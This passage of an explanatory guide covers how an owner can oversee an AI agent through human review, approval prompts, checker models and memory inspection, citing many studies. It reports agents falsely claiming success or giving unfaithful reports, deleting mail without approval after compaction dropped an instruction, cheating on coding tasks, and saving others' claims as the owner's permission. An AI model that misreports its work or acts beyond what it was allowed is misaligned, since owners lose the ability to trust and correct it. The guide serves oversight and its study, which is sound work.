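Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. They left 43 unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few had skipped the review, since 65 of the 71 attempts included at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. But in 23 attempts, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code.

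In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but a hidden defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. For the freelancer, a generic check would be scrolling through the month's rows, while a targeted one would be finding a supplier's credit note and seeing whether the spreadsheet subtracts it. Targeted checks can fail too. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

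People reviewed work more carefully after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed the previous task, but one of 11 when it had done another task correctly since the failure. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Knowledge of the subject seemed to help more than experience with agents, which made no detectable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%.

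*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents had improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response.

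Checking less as an agent improves can be sensible, and the earlier cost calculation supports it when errors become rare. The more worrying result is that people who had just missed a defect were confident, because an owner who feels sure after a quick review has little reason to check again.

### What people do at approval prompts

The best data on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. When the agent instead presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

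If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the approval prompts, Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

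The testers weren't working on their own files, so they had less to lose than an owner would. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because people who click quickly from the start are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that replaced most prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Willison points out that it still lets 11% through.

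Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for someone at a screen, but it doesn't help a freelancer whose agent starts at eight with nobody watching.

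In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described a similar range of habits, from reading each request to approving everything except a few protected tools and files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

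Those studies mostly involve programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately approved those seven 40.3% of the time.

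Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through, nearly all with a participant's approval. The two systems differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the difference, but fewer prompts didn't make this group more careful. For an action the owner would always refuse, "never" is a better rule than "ask".

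The content of a prompt seems to matter a great deal. In one scenario from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with individual invoice rows. The researchers had 80 volunteers judge such requests, with 20 people using each type of prompt:

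| What the prompt included | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

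The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts, including their own restriction. They took more than twice as long to decide, which is another reason to keep prompts rare.

### A review routine

These findings suggest a routine for the work an owner has decided to review. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the evidence for its steps varies:

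| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write the requirements first | Partly tested. People judged better when they had a list of requirements or the original restriction, but the researchers supplied it. |
| Look at the result before the explanation | Inference from the way a reasonable process misled people. |
| Ask what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find | Partly tested. Participants found errors this way, but a display with this information didn't raise the number they caught. |
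| Review in short batches | Inference from the fall in refusals during long sessions. |
| Plant a known error now and then | Proposed by researchers. Related evidence suggests that feedback helps. |

The freelancer should write the requirements before the agent starts, because people's standards change once they see a result. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant who had asked for all the recipes of a certain kind got five of the six and called that "probably good enough". Five may have been enough for recipes, but the freelancer wouldn't want to accept an incomplete set of invoices. The freelancer can also write down, beside each requirement, an observation that would prove it wasn't met. For "amounts include tax", that might be a row whose amount matches the subtotal on the invoice.

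The freelancer then compares the spreadsheet with the original invoices and notes a verdict of right, wrong or can't tell before reading the agent's report. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. The trace is still useful afterwards for specific questions, such as which web page a price came from.

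Besides asking for the agent's assumptions, the freelancer can ask what it couldn't find and what it used instead. An honest answer to the last question would have exposed the guessed aquarium price. A short answer isn't reassuring, though. Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study became suspicious when the display listed few or no assumptions.

The freelancer could check 15 invoice rows each week, which takes about 15 minutes, instead of 60 at the end of the month. No experiment here tested whether a break restores attention, but weekly review also lets the freelancer catch a misread invoice layout before the agent has repeated the mistake for a month.

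Owners can measure how well they catch errors by planting some. The earlier calculation assumed that the freelancer catches 90% of wrong invoice entries. With the other figures unchanged, checking pays for itself only if the freelancer catches more than 25%. If they caught only 13.6%, as the paid testers did, each $1 check would avoid an average loss of just 54 cents. Comparing a row with an invoice is easier than judging a command, so the freelancer probably does much better than the testers.

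Planting errors to test the freelancer's review only works if the freelancer doesn't know where they are. A friend, or a model in a separate chat, can alter one amount or delete one row in a copy of the week's spreadsheet and record the change in a file that the freelancer opens after the review. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since an invoice for $1 million would be too easy to spot. If the freelancer catches ten out of ten, the share they miss could still be as high as 26%, by the same method as for error-free invoices. Missing two of the first five would be reason enough to review more slowly or change the check.

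Planted errors may also improve reviewing. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and the feedback didn't make their confidence more accurate. The freelancer also needs to delete the altered copy after each test to keep the planted error out of the tax return.

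## Using a second AI model as the checker

A checker model is a second AI model that looks for errors in the first one's work. It can check all 1,000 of the freelancer's monthly messages without getting bored or rushing. Whether it finds the errors depends on what it can see and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

### What each arrangement adds

| Arrangement | What it adds | What it could still miss |
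|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads its work in the same conversation | Another look | An amount it misread the first time |
| The same model reads the work in a new conversation | A reading that the earlier conversation can't influence | A layout that this model tends to misread |
| Another company's model reads the work | Different training, and perhaps different mistakes | A layout that most models misread |
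| Any model also reads the trace, the original mail and the spreadsheet | Facts that the report may leave out | An invoice that never reached the mailbox |

Having a model reread its work in the same conversation is the weakest option. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. Models rated a correct piece of code above an incorrect one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% to 92% of the time in the original one.

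In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which is high only if a reviewer finds most errors and raises few false alarms. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% and reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%. So an owner who wants another review is better off starting a new conversation than asking "are you sure?" again.

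*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewers from other companies. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude rereading its own work. The scoring program may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it compared findings with an answer key in Korean, and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

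Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors. The reviewing models found at most about a fifth of missing parts, compared with around half of factual errors. Some of their false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, such as reporting that a real feature didn't exist. A checker might similarly wrongly flag a tax rate that changed after its training.

A reviewer that catches more errors can still be less useful if it also rejects many correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a small Gemini model solved 52 of 100 hard maths problems, then revised any answer that a reviewer rejected. When it reviewed its own answers, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones, and its score rose to 58, a gain that could be due to chance. A reviewer from another model family rejected only 56% of the wrong answers but just 2% of the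 right ones, and the score rose to 64. With a much weaker reviewer, no answers changed.

### Checking a report against the trace

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, checks an agent's report against its trace. It reads the whole report and the trace up to the report, but nothing later, such as a user's complaint. It picks out each claim it can check, compares the claim with the trace and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the researchers' list of common reporting errors, such as claiming that a whole task is finished when one part isn't.

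For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 (86.98%) | 289 of 484 (59.71%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
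| Flags that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The share of unfaithful claims caught is called recall (*R*), and the share of flags that were right is called precision (*P*). F1 combines them:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

For FaithDetector, this calculation gives 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so both kinds of claim count equally, even though there were almost four times as many faithful ones. A checker that approved everything would be correct on about 79% of these claims, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

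FaithDetector's gain over the simple question was 12.64 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49), mostly from catching more unfaithful claims. For example, one agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, and the model given the simple question did not.

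FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent said an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed.

The two methods differ in several ways, so the test can't show which part of FaithDetector's procedure helped most. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output. Because FaithDetector compares the report only with the trace, it could accept a claim that rests on a website's false confirmation. The checker would need to have access to the end state to catch that.

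### Confident language

A checker that has to give one verdict on a whole run may do much worse. Advani asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve on this.

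The judges tended to rate runs as successful when the agent used phrases such as "successfully updated". When comparing two failed runs, they usually rated the agent that reported its failure lower. Hiding the agent's closing message helped the best judge somewhat, but most of the problem remained.

A simple program that looked only at word patterns scored about 83% on the same measure. Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, this program found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. That comparison looks unfair to the judge. Its published precision implies that nearly half the runs in its sample were false successes, so flagging 10% of those runs could have caught at most about 21% of the false successes. The program also needs 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome to work well on a new kind of task, and few owners have that many recorded failures.

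GPT-6 Astra is much newer than Advani's judges, which may explain part of FaithDetector's better result. Still, an owner can avoid some of the risk by asking the checker about individual rows instead of whether the run went well.

### Favouring their own work

Models also tend to prefer their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies often confused this bias with accurate judgment, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's. Later studies separated the two.

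Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The answers were anonymous, so hiding the author's name does not prevent this bias. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced it.

Models favor their own answers even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with rules that a program could verify, such as "no commas". Some models were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that broke a rule if they had written it themselves. Using a panel of models from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

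The same-model reviewer in Tanveer's study had the opposite problem and rejected too many of its own right answers. The freelancer therefore can't assume a model will always be too lenient when checking its own work, and should measure both how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right answers it rejects.

### When two models make the same mistake

Another company's model should avoid self-preference, but it may still make the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their separate chances of doing so are *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both do is

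*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' judgements. In the example above, that would reduce the claims both models accept from about 2.9% to 2.2%. The reduction in the tests was also small, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Choosing a more accurate checker may help more than choosing one from a different family.

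Several other studies found strongly correlated errors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%.
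- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Between human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time.

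Many of these tests used multiple-choice questions, where a tempting wrong option leads models to the same wrong answer. Copying an amount from an invoice can go wrong in more ways, so two models may make the same mistake less often. But if an invoice prints the pre-tax amount in large type and the total in small type, both could easily copy the pre-tax amount by mistake.

### What the flags are worth

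The freelancer receives 60 invoices a month, so 1,000 invoices take about 17 months to arrive. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, 20 of the rows are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good rows would flag 16 wrong rows and 49 good ones, and miss four errors.

Now suppose the checker shares the agent's blind spot on half the errors. It can't catch those ten, and it catches 80% of the other ten:

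| | No shared blind spot | Blind spot on half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rows flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Good rows flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Total flags | 65 | 57 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 12 |
| Error rate in unflagged rows | 0.43% | 1.27% |

Even in the better case, three quarters of the flags are false alarms because there are so many good rows. That share rises as the agent improves. With only two errors in 1,000 rows, about one flag in 32 would be real, and the freelancer might stop taking flags seriously.

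The last line of the table matters most. A one-minute check of an invoice is worth the time when the error rate is above 0.56%. Without a shared blind spot, the error rate among unflagged rows is below that, so the freelancer could check only the 65 flagged rows. If the models share a blind spot, the freelancer should still check every row. The freelancer can't easily tell which case applies from the number of flags, because 65 without the blind spot is close to 57 with it.

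### Setting up a checker

Ordinary code should do any check that follows a fixed rule. It applies the rule the same way every time and doesn't favour its own work. Smyth and colleagues used code, not a model's judgement, to work out which files each agent had opened. The freelancer could divide the work like this:

| Question | Checker |
|---|---|
| Does any invoice number appear twice? | Code |
| Do the subtotal and tax add up to the total? | Code |
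| Did the agent open every message? | Code, using the trace |
| Is this a new invoice or a reminder? | Model |
| Did this archived message need an answer? | Model, then the freelancer for any it flags |

An AI model can write the code, but the freelancer should test it on rows with known errors, since a mistake in a rule will affect every invoice.

The checker should be asked specific questions that the invoice can answer, such as "Does this row show the total including tax?", rather than "Is this spreadsheet correct?", which invites a general verdict. It should see the original invoice and the row, but not the agent's explanation of why the row is right. It should also copy the line that supports its answer, so that code can confirm the line appears in the invoice, unless the invoice is a scan without readable text. The copied line may still be the wrong one, such as the subtotal, but the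 freelancer can see that at a glance.

It can also help to ask opposite questions in separate conversations. For example, the freelancer could ask whether an amount includes tax, and then whether it excludes tax. A checker that says yes to both must be wrong about one. In tests of models' written answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that this method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. The method can't expose a checker that is consistently wrong.

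Before relying on the checker, the freelancer can test it on a copy of last month's spreadsheet with 20 planted errors, including wrong amounts, duplicates and missing rows. Any errors it reports in the unaltered rows show how many false alarms to expect. The freelancer can also correct each planted error and confirm that the checker stops reporting it, as Smyth and colleagues did with the defects they planted.

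If the checker catches 16 of the 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The result may also be too high, because a model may spot errors planted by a person more easily than errors made by a model. The test should include real mistakes by the agent.

When the checker flags a row, the agent should leave it unchanged until the freelancer has looked at the invoice. In Tanveer's self-review test, the model changed three of the right answers it had rejected, and all three became wrong. A majority vote with a third model isn't a good tiebreaker, because two of the models may share a mistake. If the checker answers "can't tell" or fails to respond, the row should count as unchecked. In Tanveer's study, 16% of the reviews from another model family were unreadable, and the program treated them as approvals.

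The checker needs only read access. If it comes from another company, that company will also receive the clients' mail, so the freelancer should first make sure the clients' contracts allow this.

### Cheap checks and false assurance

An AI checker's main advantage is that it can look at work nobody would otherwise check. Checking all 840 archived messages by hand costs the freelancer more than it saves. An AI checker with the same 80% and 5% rates would flag about 55 of them a month. Reviewing those would take $14 worth of time and avoid about $60 in losses, if the freelancer recognises 90% of the real errors. Even if the checker had a blind spot on half the errors, reviewing the messages it flagged would take $12 worth of time and avoid $30 in losses. The price of running the model would reduce these gains.

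An AI checker can also start a new conversation for every invoice, so it doesn't tire as a human reviewer would. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

A checker is harder to justify for invoices, because it would replace a hand check that already saves money. If the freelancer looked only at flagged rows and recognised 90% of the errors, they would gain $2,815 over 1,000 invoices before paying for the checker, compared with $2,600 from checking every row by hand. With the shared blind spot, the gain from checking only flagged rows falls to $1,383. The checker has to catch about 74% of errors to match the hand check, and a test with 20 planted errors can't reliably show that it does.

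A row marked "checked" may get less attention than one nobody has looked at. For now, the freelancer should keep checking invoices by hand and use the model to decide which ones to examine first. For archived messages, they can review the ones the checker flagged and a random sample of the ones it passed.

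## Checking what a persistent agent remembers

If the freelancer's agent saves a wrong note in March, the mistake can reappear in every later run until someone corrects the note, even if a checker flags each resulting error.

### How an agent keeps memory

An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and several models from 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. The standing instructions, the conversation and the results of tool calls all have to fit in this window.

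The context window fills up as the agent works. Before it overflows, the software has a model summarize the older history. Docker's agent software does this by default when the window is about 90% full. In OpenClaw, the full history stays on disk, but the model receives only the summary and the most recent messages.

To carry something over to a later session, the agent or its software has to save it in a file or database. When the next run starts, the software loads some of these notes automatically, and the agent can search for others. Most memory systems search by meaning. They turn the request and each note into lists of numbers, *q* and *v*, and rank the notes by

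*similarity = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)*

Notes about the same subject as the request score close to 1. The formula doesn't include a note's age, its source or the situations it applies to, so a system that relies on it alone can retrieve a note that is outdated, came from a stranger or applies to another part of the owner's life.

OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files that the owner can open. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* and OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describe these:

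| File | Contents | Usual writer | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Standing instructions | The owner | At the start of every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | A background job, or the agent when asked | At the start of every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | A background job, or the agent when asked | At the start of every session |
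| Daily notes | Observations from each day's work | The agent | When it searches, though the last two days' notes also load after a chat reset |
| DREAMS.md | A record of changes to the memory | A background job | Never, since it is for the owner |

The background job, called dreaming, runs on a schedule by default and moves useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. It skips material from timed runs, so what the freelancer's agent learns in its eight a.m. run won't reach MEMORY.md this way, although the agent may still edit the file directly.

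If MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but gives the model a shortened copy, so the freelancer could read a rule in the file that the model never received. The command "/context list" shows the sizes of both the file and the copy.

Before compaction, OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save anything important to the daily notes. But it skips this reminder when the agent has read-only access to its own folder, a setting the owner may have chosen for safety.

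### Instructions lost in compaction

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on Summer Yue's inbox incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions.

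The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The published counts imply that the agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 that kept it (8%). *Governance Decay* (2026) reports a similar gap with other models and rules. Agents broke a rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary kept it.

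Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened partly because the summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

Across Wang and colleagues' wider tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Many of those tests used small open models and long histories assembled from separate conversations, so a leading model in ordinary use may keep more.

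*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. If so, a summary would probably keep the freelancer's instruction to enter invoices, but would be more likely to lose "don't archive questions from clients".

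The losses accumulate over repeated compactions. In long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions, compared with the roughly 3% expected if every compaction had the same independent chance of losing a rule. The difference is partly because models vary so much. Although the prompt explicitly asked each model to keep the user's constraints, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

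Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why. The models are also several releases behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may write better summaries.

Keeping rules outside the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any rules it found and attach the list to each summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. When the researchers asked models to choose between following a rule and breaking it, the models followed it 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54% (guessing would give 50%). An owner can do much the same by writing standing rules in the file that loads at the start of every session.

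### Guesses and other people's words saved as the owner's

An agent might read a supplier's email asking for faster payment and save the note "the owner wants this supplier paid quickly". The note is plausible, but the owner never said it.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems save claims as if they had more authority than their sources gave them. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, while in the other it came only from an outside source or the assistant. The researchers combined seven models with seven ways of writing memories, and 48 of the 49 combinations made this error with at least one claim. The remaining combination avoided it by saving none of the claims.

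| Model | Claims not from the user that it saved | Claims it saved with too much authority | Share of saved claims affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% |

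GPT-5.5 looks much safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the third column, mostly because it saved fewer of these claims. When it did save one, it still got the authority wrong almost half the time.

In a version of the test that required the model to save each claim, the error rate fell from 55.8% to 9.9% when the instructions also told it to record who had said what, how certain the claim was and whether the user had agreed. The freelancer could add a similar line to the agent's instructions.

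These errors matter because agents act on the notes. In a test that ran from writing a memory to using a tool, agents took an unauthorised action in 16.9% of cases. When the software labelled each memory with what its source could authorise, the rate fell to zero. The labels didn't make the agents less useful, though agents completed only about 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without them.

OpenClaw labels the origin of each memory as owner, agent, untrusted or system, and keeps untrusted material out of background updates to MEMORY.md. It can still mislabel text. If the freelancer asks the agent to summarise a supplier's email, the summary gets the label for the freelancer's turn, even though its content came from the supplier.

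Some wrong notes begin as the model's guesses. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA, an open-source assistant, treats only the user's statements as evidence about the user, while the companion app Miru also saves the model's impressions. A user can't tell from a conversation whether a reply is based on something they said or on the model's impression of them.

### Entries that were true when the agent saved them

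In *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, Rajiv also describes returning to a project after about a month. The project's notes listed fourteen repositories, or folders of code, that still needed converting. A check of about two minutes showed that the list was wrong. Unrelated work had emptied some of the repositories, and Rajiv had created others that weren't on the list.

The notes had been right when Rajiv wrote them. An agent that relied on them would have spent time on finished work, missed the new repositories, and perhaps reported truthfully that it had dealt with everything on the list. When facts change often, it is safer to save where to look them up than to save the facts themselves.

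If each of 40 facts in the agent's memory has a 2% chance of going out of date within a month, the chance that all of them are still true a month later is about 45%.

Changes are especially hard to detect when nobody states them directly. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bike route. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios like this, with three questions about each. They tested systems including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several specialised memory programs, and the best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly.

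The scenarios excluded plain corrections such as "I no longer cycle to work", which should be easier to handle. The freelancer can therefore avoid some of these errors by telling the agent directly when something changes and what the new fact replaces.

Even then, the old entry may come back. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that a contradiction tends to score as more similar to the original statement than a reworded duplicate does. "My accountant is Dana Ortiz" and "My accountant is Lee Park" are almost identical, and a search for "accountant" will probably find both. OpenClaw's search halves a note's weight every 30 days, which favours the newer version. But a six-month-old note that is still true gets only about 1/64 of the weight of one from today, unless a high importance score makes up for it.

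It is better to mark an old entry as replaced, with the date, than to delete it. *PACMI* (2026) points out that outdated memories are sometimes useful. The freelancer, for example, may need the former accountant's name for a question about last year's tax return.

An owner might ask the agent to tidy its own memory. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model compared each new statement with the five most similar stored facts, then kept, rewrote or deleted each of those facts. Afterwards, only 1.3% of answers used an outdated fact. But the model also deleted facts unrelated to the new statement, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of facts. The freelancer should copy the memory before any automatic clean-up and check what the clean-up deleted.

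### Preferences used in the wrong setting

A note can be accurate, current and from the owner, but still not belong in the task at hand. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note about a private medical condition influencing a work email. The researchers tested OpenClaw and three other memory systems with several models. They also measured whether a personal trait, such as impatience, led the agent to choose riskier tool settings, for example by skipping an approval step.

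| Model | Used a memory in the wrong setting, with OpenClaw | Chose the wrong tool settings, without memory | Chose the wrong tool settings, with OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.5% | 45.7% | 82.9% |

The tests targeted this kind of failure, so it should be less common in ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, judged the results, and newer models may behave differently. But the comparison is informative because all three models chose the wrong settings more often with the user's notes than without them.

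Stored opinions had a similar effect. Averaged over six models, agents agreed too readily with the user in 19% of cases without memory and in 44% with OpenClaw's memory. So if the freelancer has told the agent that a client is unreasonable, the agent may summarize that client's next complaint unfairly.

Zhang and colleagues also built MemGate, a small filter between the memory search and the model. It compares each note with the current request and reduces the influence of the parts that don't fit. With OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, it cut the use of memories in the wrong setting from 27.0% to 3.5%, and the score on a general memory test rose from 38.9 to 40.8. An owner without such a filter can write in each note where it applies, for example "keep replies to sales offers short" instead of "prefers short replies".

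### One approval saved as a standing permission

If the freelancer lets the agent send one reply to a client in May, and the agent saves "may send replies to this client", it has recorded a one-time approval as a permanent one.

Liu and colleagues argue that every approval should have a scope that the owner can state in a sentence, such as "once", "for this conversation" or "always, for this recipient". They would never let software remember a payment approval, even if the owner chose "always". Meta's Muse stores permissions in a separate program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Each permission can apply once, for a task, for a limited time or until the owner revokes it.

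OpenClaw advises writing down when a permission applies, when it expires and who gave it. It also warns that memory "does not enforce policy". The freelancer should therefore keep permissions in the software's approval settings and delete any that appear in the agent's notes. If a note gives the agent permission to send mail but the mail connection doesn't allow it, the note can do little harm.

### An inspection routine

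The freelancer can inspect the agent's memory once a month, and after any mistake that seems to come from a saved note:

1. Export the memory, or copy its files to a folder the agent can't change, and compare it with last month's copy. In OpenClaw, DREAMS.md also shows what the background job changed.
2. Mark each entry with its source and date. If the source isn't recorded, search the conversations and mail for it. An entry that can't be traced should be treated as a guess.
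3. Correct, limit or delete entries that are wrong, outdated or too broad.
4. Move standing rules to the instruction file.
5. Start a new session and ask the agent to do something that depends on a fact that has changed.

Here is what the freelancer might find on 30 November:

| Memory before | What the freelancer finds | Memory after |
|---|---|---|
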